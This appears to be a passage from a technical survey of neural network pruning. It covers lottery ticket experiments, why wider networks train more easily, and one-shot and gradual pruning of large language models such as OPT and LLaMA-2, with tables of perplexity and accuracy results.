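Later designers removed most of the fully connected weights without any pruning. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer produces 512 channels, each a grid of 7 by 7 numbers. The first fully connected layer links all 25,088 of these numbers to 4,096 units, which takes 103 million weights. Two architectures that Han and colleagues mention, Network in Network and GoogLeNet, instead replace each channel's grid with its average, a step called global average pooling. A VGG-16 built this way would pass only 512 numbers to its final layer, which would need 512,000 weights to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

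Removing the fully connected layers made trained image classifiers harder to adapt to new tasks, because engineers often adapt them by retraining only those layers. GoogLeNet's designers added one linear layer back for that reason. The smaller design still spread. ResNet-50 has 24 million weights according to *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures* (Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2021), less than a fifth as many as VGG-16.

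The overall reductions of 9 times for AlexNet and 13 times for VGG-16 are therefore weak evidence of how far newer classifiers can shrink. The convolutional layers are a better guide. Pruning left about 37% of the weights in AlexNet's convolutional layers and about a third in VGG-16's, a reduction of roughly three times in both.

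## The lottery ticket experiments: why the small network is hard to train from the start

If AlexNet works as well with 6.7 million weights as with 61 million, training the small network from the start should save energy. Researchers had tried this with pruned networks but usually got worse results, as Han and colleagues had found. Frankle and Carbin (2018) found in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a small network can sometimes learn the task from the start, but only with the right initial weights.

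### Train, prune, reset

Frankle and Carbin trained a network from random starting weights, deleted the weights closest to zero, and reset the remaining ones to their starting values. Then they trained this smaller network, keeping the deleted weights at zero. They usually repeated the cycle, deleting about 20% of the remaining weights each time. They called the small network a "winning ticket" if it became at least as accurate as the full one in no more training steps, because its connections had drawn lucky starting weights.

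One test used the digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. With 21% of its weights, the reset network reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5%, it was more than 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network. Its accuracy fell back to the full network's level only at 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights, which is less than half as many as in the narrowest classifier that Schoots and colleagues trained.

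The other networks learned to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The table shows how far Frankle and Carbin could prune each network before it became less accurate than the original.

| Network | Weights | Smallest share that kept the accuracy | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 266,000 | 3.6% | 9,600 |
| 2 convolutional layers | 4.3 million | about 2% | 86,000 |
| 4 convolutional layers | 2.4 million | about 2% | 48,000 |
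| 6 convolutional layers | 1.7 million | about 2% | 34,000 |
| VGG-19 | 20 million | 1.5% | 300,000 |
| ResNet-20 | 274,000 | 11.8% | 32,000 |

The starting values mattered as well as the connections. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections in the digit classifier but drew new random starting values, accuracy fell below the original network's when 21% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% when they kept the original starting values. At 21%, the redrawn network also took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss as the one with the original values. The surviving weights moved further during training than the others did, which suggests that their starting values were not already close to the final ones.

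Starting values matter less when a network still has more weights than it needs. Other researchers had removed up to 80% of the weights in VGG-19, retrained the rest from new random values, and matched the original accuracy. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this and found that the original starting values made a difference only after heavier pruning.

### Larger networks need a later starting point

Frankle and Carbin had to change the training recipe to get the results for VGG-19 and ResNet-20 in the last two rows of the table. At the usual learning rate, resetting these networks to their starting weights worked no better than drawing new ones. Resetting worked once they raised the learning rate gradually from zero, and for ResNet-20 they also had to use a lower peak rate.

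Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, investigated why the small network is hard to train from the start. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, showing each copy the examples in a different random order, then mixed the two sets of final weights in various proportions. They called the network stable if the mixtures worked about as well as the two copies, which meant that both copies had reached the same low region of the loss. In all but the smallest network, the digit classifier, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing, so the order of the examples had led the copies to different regions.

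Pruned networks showed the same difference. They matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable, and at ordinary settings the larger ones were not stable from the start. When ResNet-50 was pruned and reset to its starting weights, its accuracy on ImageNet ended 2.4 percentage points below the full network's, and a random choice of connections did almost as well.

The solution was to "rewind" the surviving weights to their values from an early training step. Frankle and colleagues found that the pruned networks became stable, and at about the same point recovered their full accuracy, when they rewound them to these points:

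| Network | Accuracy lost if reset to the start | Point in training from which the pruned network was stable |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 3.2 points | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | 2.8 points | 1.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 points | 3.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 points | 5.5% |

Large networks therefore contain small trainable ones early in training, though not necessarily at the start. But Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, showed that if the training method is stable from the start, the small networks inside large ones can also be trained from their original starting weights.

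### The Game of Life

Nobody knows the smallest network that would work for image classification, so it is hard to tell how much larger a network has to be for training to succeed. *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* (Springer and Kenyon, 2020) uses a task with a known solution. The Game of Life is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a cell with exactly three living neighbours is alive next, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell is dead.

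A convolutional network with 25 weights, including biases, can compute one step of Conway's Game of Life. Let s be twice the number of living neighbours, plus 1 if the cell itself is alive. The cell is alive in the next step exactly when s is 5, 6 or 7. One ReLU unit computes s − 6 and another computes 6 − s, each giving 0 when the result is negative, so their sum is the distance of s from 6. A third unit computes 2 minus that distance, which is positive only when s is 5, 6 or 7, and an output unit turns the result into a yes or no. Springer and Kenyon set the weights of such a network by hand, and it made no errors.

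Training rarely found a solution. Of 64 of these networks, each trained from a different random start on a million random boards, only 3 learned the rule. More than half the runs succeeded once the network was three times as wide, with 85 weights. To predict two steps ahead, 48 weights are enough in principle, but none of the 64 networks of that size succeeded, and the network had to be four times as wide before most runs did. For three to five steps, fewer than half the runs succeeded even at 24 times the minimum width.

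Successful starting weights were also fragile. When Springer and Kenyon randomly flipped the sign of one weight in a set that had led to a solution, about 20% of the altered networks failed. Flipping four to six signs made more than half fail. The 25-weight network also succeeded much more often when the training boards had a particular share of living cells, so extra weights were not the only remedy.

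### More tickets, more chances?

Frankle and Carbin made two claims that writers often confuse. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large random network contains a small one that, trained alone from its own starting weights, can match the large one. Their experiments support this for small image classifiers. Their second claim, which they described as an untested conjecture, is that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized small network within the large one. Large networks would then be easier to train because they contain more small networks that might be well initialized.

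Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner test the conjecture in the paper mentioned earlier. They accept the hypothesis, but they collected more than 30 passages from papers, lecture slides and blog posts that use the lottery to explain why large networks train well. If that explanation were right, a network containing a winning ticket would always train well, whatever its other weights were.

They trained networks with four hidden units to copy a teacher that also had four. Of 100 random starts, seven reached practically zero error. They then added a fifth unit to each of these seven starts, trying 30 different sets of random weights for it, and trained the larger networks. Only about 65% of these runs succeeded. The fifth unit changes the network's output, which changes the error signals that the other four receive. It also has to end up harmless itself.

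This network is tiny, and the result was milder in a larger one. Martinelli and colleagues took winning tickets of a classifier with six convolutional layers and restored half of the deleted connections. Accuracy did not suffer when the restored weights had ordinary random values. It fell only when they chose the values so that the ticket's first gradient pointed as nearly as possible in the opposite direction. Containing a winning ticket therefore does not guarantee that a network will train well.

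The conjecture also fails to predict how quickly success improves with width. A network with five units contains five groups of four, one with six contains 15, and one with seven contains 35. If each group were an independent ticket that failed half the time, all of them would fail together in 3% of five-unit networks, 0.003% of six-unit networks, and one in 34 billion seven-unit networks. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 networks at each width, and the failure rate fell far more slowly than this kind of calculation predicts, because groups that share units do not succeed or fail independently.

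A weaker version of the lottery may still hold. The predicted failure rate falls more slowly than the measured one if only groups with no units in common count as separate tickets, and faster if each single unit counts as a ticket. Luck with individual units could therefore be part of the explanation, as in Pinson's race.

*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) describes a task where a small network's success depends on its starting weights. The inputs form four clusters, as in XOR, and a network with four hidden units can separate them only if one unit starts in each quadrant. If all quadrants are equally likely, four random units cover all four 9% of the time, and ten units do so 78% of the time.

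### Escape dimensions

Martinelli and colleagues explain the benefit of width by its effect on local minima, which are sets of weights where every small change raises the loss. Gradient descent stops at a local minimum even if much better weights exist elsewhere. Extra units can turn a local minimum into a saddle point, where moving in at least one direction lowers the loss.

For example, suppose a network whose hidden units square their totals instead of using ReLU has to learn x1² + x2² from four examples, with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) and answers 1, 1, 2 and 2. With one hidden unit, training can end with incoming weights of (1, 0) and an outgoing weight of 5/3, giving an output of 5/3 × x1². The squared errors add up to 1.67. Tilting the incoming weights to (1, 0.1) or (1, −0.1) raises the sum to 1.83, so the unit is stuck.

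If two copies replace this unit, each with half its outgoing weight, the output and the errors stay the same. But the copies' incoming weights can now move in opposite directions, to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The unwanted x1 × x2 terms then cancel, a little of the missing x2² appears, and the sum of squared errors falls to 1.61. Two units can eventually fit the examples exactly, with incoming weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) and outgoing weights of one half.

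Exact copies would stay identical, so the escape depends on the small differences that random starting weights provide.

Fukumizu and Amari proved the general result in 2000. Every point where a narrow network's gradient is zero has counterparts in every wider network, found by copying units in this way. The counterparts of a local minimum are mostly saddle points, although some can still trap training and others slow it down. Later work extended the theorem to deeper networks. Martinelli and colleagues call the new downhill directions "escape dimensions", and each extra unit can add as many of them as it has weights.

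Martinelli and colleagues trained a three-unit network to copy a four-unit teacher, and it got stuck at a small nonzero error. They then went back to the network's initial state, split one unit into two almost identical copies, and trained again. The resulting four-unit network followed nearly the same path and slowed down at about the same error, but then the weights of the two copies diverged and the network reached the teacher's weights. In a similar test with four units split into five, the larger network escaped the point where the smaller one got stuck, but stopped at another local minimum with a lower error.

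This account explains both findings about small networks. A narrow network has good solutions, but few starting points lead to them, and a winning ticket is one of those few. The evidence is strongest for small networks trained to match a teacher network. Based on counts of saddle points, exact solutions seem to start outnumbering saddle points at about 1.5 times the necessary width, but we can't tell from these counts which points training reaches.

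### Wider networks take fewer steps

Extra width can also speed up training that would have succeeded anyway. Gradient descent uses one learning rate for all weights, and it has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, so progress in the flattest direction is slow. The condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures how severe this problem is.

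*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar et al., 2026) calculates how copying units changes the curvatures. If m copies replace one unit and share its outgoing weight equally, the curvature for the incoming weights falls by a factor of m, and the curvature for the outgoing weight rises by the same factor. Suppose the incoming curvature is 100, the outgoing curvature is 1, and the weights don't interact. Four copies would change the curvatures to 25 and 4, reducing the condition number from 100 to about 6, and ten copies would make them equal. With more than ten, the outgoing weight would become the steeper direction and the condition number would rise again.

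In the experiments, student networks 8 to 64 units wide learned to match a teacher network with 8 units. The condition number and the number of training steps both fell steadily as the students got wider. Conditioning also improved with width in convolutional networks, small transformers, and networks that learned directly from data. The mathematics proves that better-conditioned solutions exist in wider networks, but the evidence that gradient descent finds them is only experimental.

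A wider network can train in fewer steps without using less energy, because each step takes more arithmetic. Van Rossum and Pache's wider networks trained on digits, for instance, needed fewer images but more weight updates overall.

### Double descent

Larger networks can also be more accurate on new data. In double descent, the error on new data falls as a network grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the network first becomes able to fit every training example, and then falls again.

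At the peak, very few settings of the weights fit the training data exactly, and the network's output has to change sharply between examples to reproduce their noise. For example, suppose the right answer always equals the first input, and a two-weight model is trained on inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) with noisy answers 1.1 and 0.9. The only exact fit has weights (1, 1), so for a new input of (1, 1) the model predicts 2 instead of 1. Suppose the model is then given a third, irrelevant input, which is 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights becomes about (1, 0.01, 0.10), and the model predicts 1.11 for an input of (1, 1, 1). The prediction is more accurate because the third weight can fit the noise with a much smaller value than the second weight needed.

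*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) includes a standard demonstration, in which ResNet-18 networks are trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. These conditions make the peak in test error easy to see. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the peak is no longer expected when training uses methods such as early stopping, and it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Double descent is therefore poor evidence that large language models need all their weights.

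A larger model that is more accurate does not necessarily use all of its capacity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that in the second descent, larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible.

### Which weights the finished network still needs

Escape directions and better conditioning only help while the weights are changing. Sareen and colleagues trained a student with 10 hidden units to match a teacher with 2, until the error was zero. Eight of the student's units formed two groups, one for each teacher unit. The units in each group had the same incoming weights as their teacher unit, and their outgoing weights added up to its outgoing weight. The other two units cancelled each other out. Merging each group into one unit and removing the cancelling pair would leave 2 units without changing any output. The extra units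 may have helped training reach the solution, but the trained network does not need them.

Frankle and colleagues measured how many weights two image classifiers needed to stay within 0.2 percentage points of the full network's accuracy. They pruned the networks either by weight size after full training or at random, then reset the remaining weights to their values from the start of training or from an early step.

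| Network on CIFAR-10 | All weights | Enough if chosen at random | Enough if chosen by size after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | 2.5 million (16.8%) | 176,000 (1.2%) |
| ResNet-20 | 274,000 | 219,000 (80%) | 37,000 (13.4%) |

About 12 million of VGG-16's weights were unnecessary even for training, except perhaps in the first few steps. Another 2.3 million helped training find a good solution but could be removed afterwards. ResNet-20 has far fewer weights, and only a fifth of them were unnecessary for training. About two thirds helped training but could be removed afterwards. A better way of choosing which weights to remove could change any of these numbers.

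These results concern classifiers at a fixed accuracy, and they do not settle how many weights in a language model help only during training.

Winning tickets do not reduce the computation needed for training either. Reducing the digit classifier to 3.6% of its weights takes about 15 rounds of training. On hardware that skipped every deleted weight, these rounds would require about 4.8 times the arithmetic of training the full network once. On ordinary hardware, they would require about 15 times the arithmetic of that single run.

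There is no known shortcut for finding the tickets in advance. Maene and colleagues found that tickets retrain to the same region of solutions as the full network, which implies that this kind of pruning could not have found them without training the full network first. A large enough random network contains small networks that do the task with no training at all, but *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) notes that finding them is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. Some methods avoid training the full network by keeping the network sparse throughout training and moving its connections around. Developers who use winning tickets still have to train the full network at least once, so any energy they save comes from using the small network afterwards, as with ordinary pruning.

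## Pruning large language models: how much can go, and at what loss

Han and colleagues spent more than twice as long retraining AlexNet during pruning as training it originally. Retraining on that scale would take too much computation for most language models with billions of weights, so two methods from 2023 prune without any retraining, an approach researchers call one-shot pruning.

### Deleting half the weights in one pass

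*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) prunes each layer separately. It runs 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, through the model and records each layer's inputs. For each layer, it then looks for weights that include the required share of zeros and still give nearly the same outputs for those inputs.

Each output unit has its own row of weights, so the method can treat the rows separately. The squared error of one row is an exact parabola in its weights, which makes the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula exact as well. Deleting weight m and adjusting the others in the best way raises the squared error by

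w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm.

Here H is the matrix of products of every pair of inputs, summed over the sample text, and [H⁻¹]_mm is the m-th diagonal entry of its inverse.

For example, suppose a unit has weights (1, 1) and the sample text gives it two pairs of inputs, (1, 1) and (2, 1.5). The outputs are 2 and 3.5. Deleting the second weight without changing the first would lower them to 1 and 2. But the two inputs rise and fall together, so increasing the first weight can make up for most of the loss. Raising it to 1.8 gives outputs of 1.8 and 3.6, with a total squared error of 0.05. Deleting the first weight and raising the second to 2.23 would leave a total squared error of 0.077, so the method deletes the second weight.

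In a real layer, every row loses different weights and would need its own inverse, which would take far too long to compute. Frantar and Alistarh therefore process the inputs in a fixed order and adjust only the weights that come later in that order, so all rows can share one series of inverses. Pruning a model with 175 billion weights then takes about four hours on one GPU.

The SparseGPT paper measures the damage from pruning mainly by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to an even guess among eight possible next tokens, so lower is better. OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022, had a perplexity of 8.35 on Wikipedia text before pruning and 8.21 after SparseGPT removed half its weights. Its average accuracy on five language tests was 70.3% before and 70.5% after. Deleting the smallest half of the weights in each layer instead raised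 the perplexity to about 43,000, although AlexNet had lost no accuracy when half its weights were deleted that way without retraining.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, give a reason for the difference. In large language models, a few of the inputs to each layer are about 100 times larger than the rest, so even a small weight on one of them can contribute a lot to the output. Their method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's absolute value by the overall size of its input in the sample text, deletes the weights with the lowest scores in each row, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Apart from a constant factor, the square of this score equals the saliency that Optimal Brain Damage would compute for a single row.

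At 50% sparsity, Wanda worked about as well as SparseGPT. LLaMA-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, scored 67.08% on seven multiple-choice tests before pruning and 67.03% after. But its perplexity rose from 3.12 to 3.98, more than halfway to the 4.57 of LLaMA-2-13B, which has less than a fifth as many weights.

Deleting more weights soon severely degrades the model. Removing 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 84.5. Perplexity still reached 29.7 when Sun and colleagues adjusted the remaining weights.

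### Pruning slowly, up to 99%

Two papers from September and October 2026 go much further by deleting weights in small steps and training the model between them. BEST, the method in Jang, Lee and colleagues' *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), deletes weights in 50 rounds during the first 2,000 training steps, then trains the remaining weights for another 2,000. It again scores each weight with Optimal Brain Damage's ½ × curvature × w², but takes the curvature from the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps, which requires no extra computation. BEST ranks all the weights in the model together, whereas the one-shot methods delete the same share from every layer.

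*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents ETAPS, which prunes in 32 stages. To save memory, it freezes the original weights and trains only a small, movable set of corrections to them. Pruning LLaMA-2-7B takes 1.7 hours on one H200 GPU. BEST takes about 10 hours on four older A100s, but its main results also use about eight times as much training text, 524 million tokens against 67 million. Jang and colleagues repeated their runs with the smaller budget, so the table compares the two methods with the same amount of training text. It lists LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is 5.47 without pruning.

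| Sparsity | SparseGPT | SparseGPT, then 524M tokens of retraining | BEST, 524M tokens | BEST, 67M tokens | ETAPS, 67M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26.0 | 7.74 | 7.52 | 12.58 | 10.99 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 | 18.84 | 20.98 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 | 24.34 | 28.56 |
| 99% | failed | 35.53 | 19.67 | 41.05 | 46.13 |

With equal amounts of text, ETAPS is better at 70% sparsity and BEST is better at 90% and above. Most of the improvement over one-shot pruning comes from the extra training, since even SparseGPT followed by ordinary retraining avoids the collapse. Pruning gradually helps further at high sparsity. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues deleted 90% of the weights in one step and then trained with the same number of corrections, perplexity was 34.17, compared with 20.98 for gradual pruning. At 50% sparsity, the single step was slightly better.

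The models pruned to 90% sparsity are much weaker than the originals. LLaMA-2-7B scores about 60% on seven multiple-choice tests before pruning. At 90% sparsity it scores 42.3% with BEST and 38.8% with ETAPS. Guessing would score about 36%, since four of the tests offer four options and three offer two. At 70% sparsity, BEST's model scores 52.1%, which keeps about two thirds of the original's advantage over guessing.

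A pruned model can perform worse or better than an unpruned model of about the same size. Randrianantenaina and colleagues cut LLaMA-2-70B by 90%, which left about seven billion weights and a perplexity of 11.69. The unpruned LLaMA-2-7B has about as many weights and less than half the perplexity. In a test on much smaller models, pruning 90.5% of OPT-1.3B's weights with BEST gave a perplexity of 25.2, compared with 27.6 for OPT-125M, which is about the size of what remained.

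LLaMA-2-7B at 95% sparsity generated text 3.2 times as fast as the full model and needed 6.2 times less memory when run on one RTX 3090 GPU with software written for sparse models. Both gains were smaller than the 20-fold reduction in weights.

### What the usual scores miss

Pruning harms a model's ability to produce its own answers more than it harms perplexity or multiple-choice accuracy. Jang and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, without answer options, that people typed into Google.

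| Sparsity | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.1% | 87.6% | 25.9% |
| 70% | 57.8% | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| 90% | 44.8% | 2.4% | 5.6% |

In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find the total pay of a worker who earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for five hours of overtime. The model with 70% of its weights removed correctly calculated the regular pay of $400 and the overtime rate of $12, but it didn't multiply that rate by five, so it answered $412 instead of $460. With 95% removed, it only repeated parts of the question.

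Skipped steps help explain why GSM8K scores fall fastest. If a problem takes five steps and each step succeeds independently, a drop in the success rate per step from 97.4% to 77.6% lowers the score from 88% to 28%. A multiple-choice question needs only one comparison between options, so the same drop lowers multiple-choice scores much less.

Pruning can also make reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before an answer, more likely to run out of tokens before they finish. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several of these models with SparseGPT and gave them competition maths problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. On problems that one 7-billion-weight model had solved before pruning, 3.8% of its answers hit the limit at 50% sparsity and 16.8% did at 60%. The share of answers that were complete but wrong rose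 only from 4.5% to 5.4% over the same range.

About 41% of the unfinished reasoning chains at 60% sparsity already contained the right answer, typically after about 2,100 tokens. The model generated nearly eight times that many tokens in total without giving a final answer. Raising the token limit to 65,536 produced at most three more correct answers in any setting. Pruning can therefore increase the energy per answer even if it lowers the energy per token.

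Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether pruning had destroyed the signal for stopping. They fed the unpruned model's correct reasoning chains into the pruned model and measured the probability of the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the original had stopped. The probability was 0.92 at 60% sparsity but only 0.04 at 70%. The signal therefore survived at 60%, but the pruned model often failed to reach a suitable stopping point in its own chains because it fell into loops. After one repeated paragraph, the next was also a repeat 33% of the time, compared with 3% for the unpruned model. Shifting the network's activations in a fixed direction made the pruned models stop more often and recovered some of the lost accuracy, without changing their weights.

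Removing whole units causes the same fault. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed units from models for maths and programming, starting with those least active on the target task relative to other text. A 7-billion-weight maths model scored 94.5% on GSM8K before pruning, 85.7% after losing 20% of the units in its feed-forward layers, and 57.9% after losing 35%. After it lost 30%, almost all of its outputs (99.7%) ended in a loop or lacked an end marker, but it still scored 68.7% because the researchers counted correct answers even when a loop followed them.

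Further training on the task raised the score at 35% from 57.9% to 73.8%. But the units were not interchangeable. Random removal did more damage at every level, and removing the 10% of units most specific to the task made performance collapse.

### Removing whole layers

Engineers can also remove whole layers or, in models that use only some of their weights for each token, whole groups of weights called experts. A transformer can run without some of its layers because each layer adds its result to a running total, which passes unchanged to the next layer if one is missing. The shorter model needs no special software.

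A poor result from layer removal might only mean that the engineers chose the wrong layers. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ruled this out for four models by grouping the layers in pairs and removing every possible set of up to six pairs, or up to four in the largest model. This produced about 53,000 pruned models. They also tested a repair that replaces each run of missing layers with a single linear map, fitted on sample text and folded into the weights of the layer before. The table shows the best results for the largest removals.

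| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity before | Best removal | Best removal with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

The perplexities are higher than in the other experiments partly because the test passages are only 256 tokens long. Even with the best possible choice and the repair, removing 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers multiplied its perplexity by 2.6. A few layers, usually the earliest, were indispensable. Removing any one of three to five pairs, depending on the model, more than doubled the perplexity.

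Layers also depend on their neighbours. Removing two nearby pairs did more damage than removing each alone did in total, and this effect faded over about three to six layers. Without repair, it was therefore best to spread larger removals out. With repair, it was best to remove a single block, or a block and one separate run, because one linear map could replace much of what neighbouring layers did together.

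Whether a layer counts as redundant depends on what else engineers remove, how they compensate for the removal, and how they measure redundancy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, compare two existing methods that each remove seven layers from LLaMA-2-7B. One chooses layers by their effect on perplexity, and the other by how little they change the direction of the running total that each layer adds to. Only three of the seven layers are the same in both methods.

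### Pruning or training a small model

Another way to get a small model is to train one directly. Xu, Lu and colleagues compared this with pruning in *Small LLMs* (June 2026), using models with the Llama-3.1-8B design. They trained the 8-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it by half with several methods, and trained the pruned models on another 50 billion. They also trained networks from random weights, with the same layout or pattern of zeros as the pruned models, on either the last 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table shows average accuracy on eight language tests.

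| What the pruning removes | Method | Random start, 50B tokens | Pruned model | Random start, 250B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Minitron-depth | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Units | Minitron-width | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Units and attention heads | FLAP | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Layers and units | Sheared LLaMA | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Scattered weights | Wanda | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
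| Scattered weights | SparseGPT | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

With only 50 billion tokens, the pruned models led the smaller dense networks by four to nine points. The lead shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more weights, and almost vanished at 81%. With all 250 billion tokens, the smaller networks matched or beat two of the four models that had lost whole layers or units, but the models with scattered deletions kept a lead of about one point. Xu and colleagues conclude that individual weights carry knowledge from the large model that extra training does not fully replace. That lead is small, though, and unlike smaller dense networks, models with scattered deletions ran no faster on the chips they used.

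Training runs that use the same number of tokens can take different amounts of computation. If each weight takes one multiplication per token, training a model with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, then a pruned version with 4.5 billion weights on another 50 billion, takes 200 × 8 + 50 × 4.5 = 1,825 units of computation. Training the smaller network from scratch on all 250 billion tokens takes 250 × 4.5 = 1,125 units, or 38% less. But if the large model already exists, pruning it adds only 225 units, a fifth of the computation needed to train the smaller network from scratch.

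### Weights and training tokens

Frantar and Alistarh noticed that larger OPT models lost less from pruning and speculated that overparameterization was the reason. This was plausible for models of that period, if overparameterization means having more weights than training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights and about 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per weight. DeepMind's Gopher (2021) had 280 billion weights and also about 300 billion training tokens, or 1.1 per weight.

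Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind changed this practice with *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that as training computation increases, weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They trained their model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. It outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the weights and about the same training computation. Since then, developers have trained smaller models on far more tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained all sizes of LLaMA-2 (2023) on 2 trillion tokens, which is 286 per weight for the smallest. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B (2025) on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,400 per weight.

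If weights are removable because training data is scarce, models trained on more tokens per weight should lose more from pruning. The table gives a rough test, using one-shot results for SparseGPT at 50% sparsity. The token count for every OPT model is taken to be about 180 billion, the size of Meta's training corpus.

| Model | Training tokens per weight | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change |
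|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 138 | 14.62 | 17.46 | +19% |
| OPT-6.7B | 27 | 10.86 | 11.55 | +6% |
| OPT-66B | 2.7 | 9.34 | 9.32 | 0% |
| OPT-175B | 1.0 | 8.35 | 8.21 | −2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 286 | 5.12 | 6.51 | +27% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 29 | 3.12 | 3.98 | +28% |

The pattern holds among the OPT models, although size and tokens per weight change together, so either could explain it. It does not hold among the LLaMA-2 models, where the largest and smallest lose about the same share despite a tenfold difference in tokens per weight. This ratio can't be the only cause, because LLaMA-2-70B loses far more than OPT-6.7B even though the ratio is almost the same for both. The LLaMA-2 models also predict text much better before pruning, so they have more to lose.

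### How much a weight can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that language models can memorize about 3.6 bits per weight, so a model's capacity can be compared with the size of its training data. The researchers trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could predict them only by memorizing them. The amount memorized stopped growing once a model reached its capacity. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised that capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

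If each weight can store 3.6 bits, OPT-175B could hold 630 billion bits, or 3.5 bits per token of its training corpus. Its perplexity of 8.35 means that its predictions leave about 3.1 bits of uncertainty per token, so by this estimate it had roughly enough capacity to memorize the entire corpus. LLaMA-2-7B could hold only about 1/80 of a bit per training token. These calculations estimate capacity and do not show what the models memorized.

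A capacity of 3.6 bits per weight also suggests that the usual 16 bits are more than necessary. Quantization exploits this by rounding weights to 8 or 4 bits. Frantar and Alistarh combined it with pruning by deleting half of OPT-175B's weights and rounding the rest to 4 bits. One more bit per position records which weights remain, so the model takes 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 bits per original weight. Its perplexity was 8.29, slightly better than the original model's 8.35. Rounding all the weights to 3 bits without pruning gave 8.68.

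For a model of fixed size, rounding the weights after training does more damage the more tokens the model was trained on. Beyond some point, further training makes the rounded model worse, although it still improves the original. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, using formulas fitted to more than 465 training runs.

This is consistent with the idea that training on more data stores more information in each weight and leaves less room for error. The result also makes OPT-175B a poor guide to current models, because it was trained on only about one token per weight. However, the evidence comes from rounding weights, not deleting them, and Kumar and colleagues checked their formulas only on models of up to 1.7 billion weights.

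### Waste or rare knowledge

Removable weights could be waste, or they could store knowledge that the usual tests rarely sample. The strongest evidence for waste is OPT-175B, which lost half its weights without retraining and got no worse on any reported average. Retraining LLaMA-7B adds some support, since the remaining weights took over most of what the deleted ones did. When Sun and colleagues removed half its weights, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.2% and perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26. Three days of retraining on four GPUs, at the same sparsity, brought accuracy back to 58.2% and perplexity to 5.98.

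However, such averages can hide the loss of rare facts. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a rare fact, and that pruning lowers the probability of the right token from 50% to 0.05%. The average loss rises by ln(1,000) / 1,000 = 0.007, which raises a perplexity of 5.68 only to 5.72, although the model would almost never produce those facts. Multiple-choice tests can also hide such forgetting, because they list the right answer among the options.

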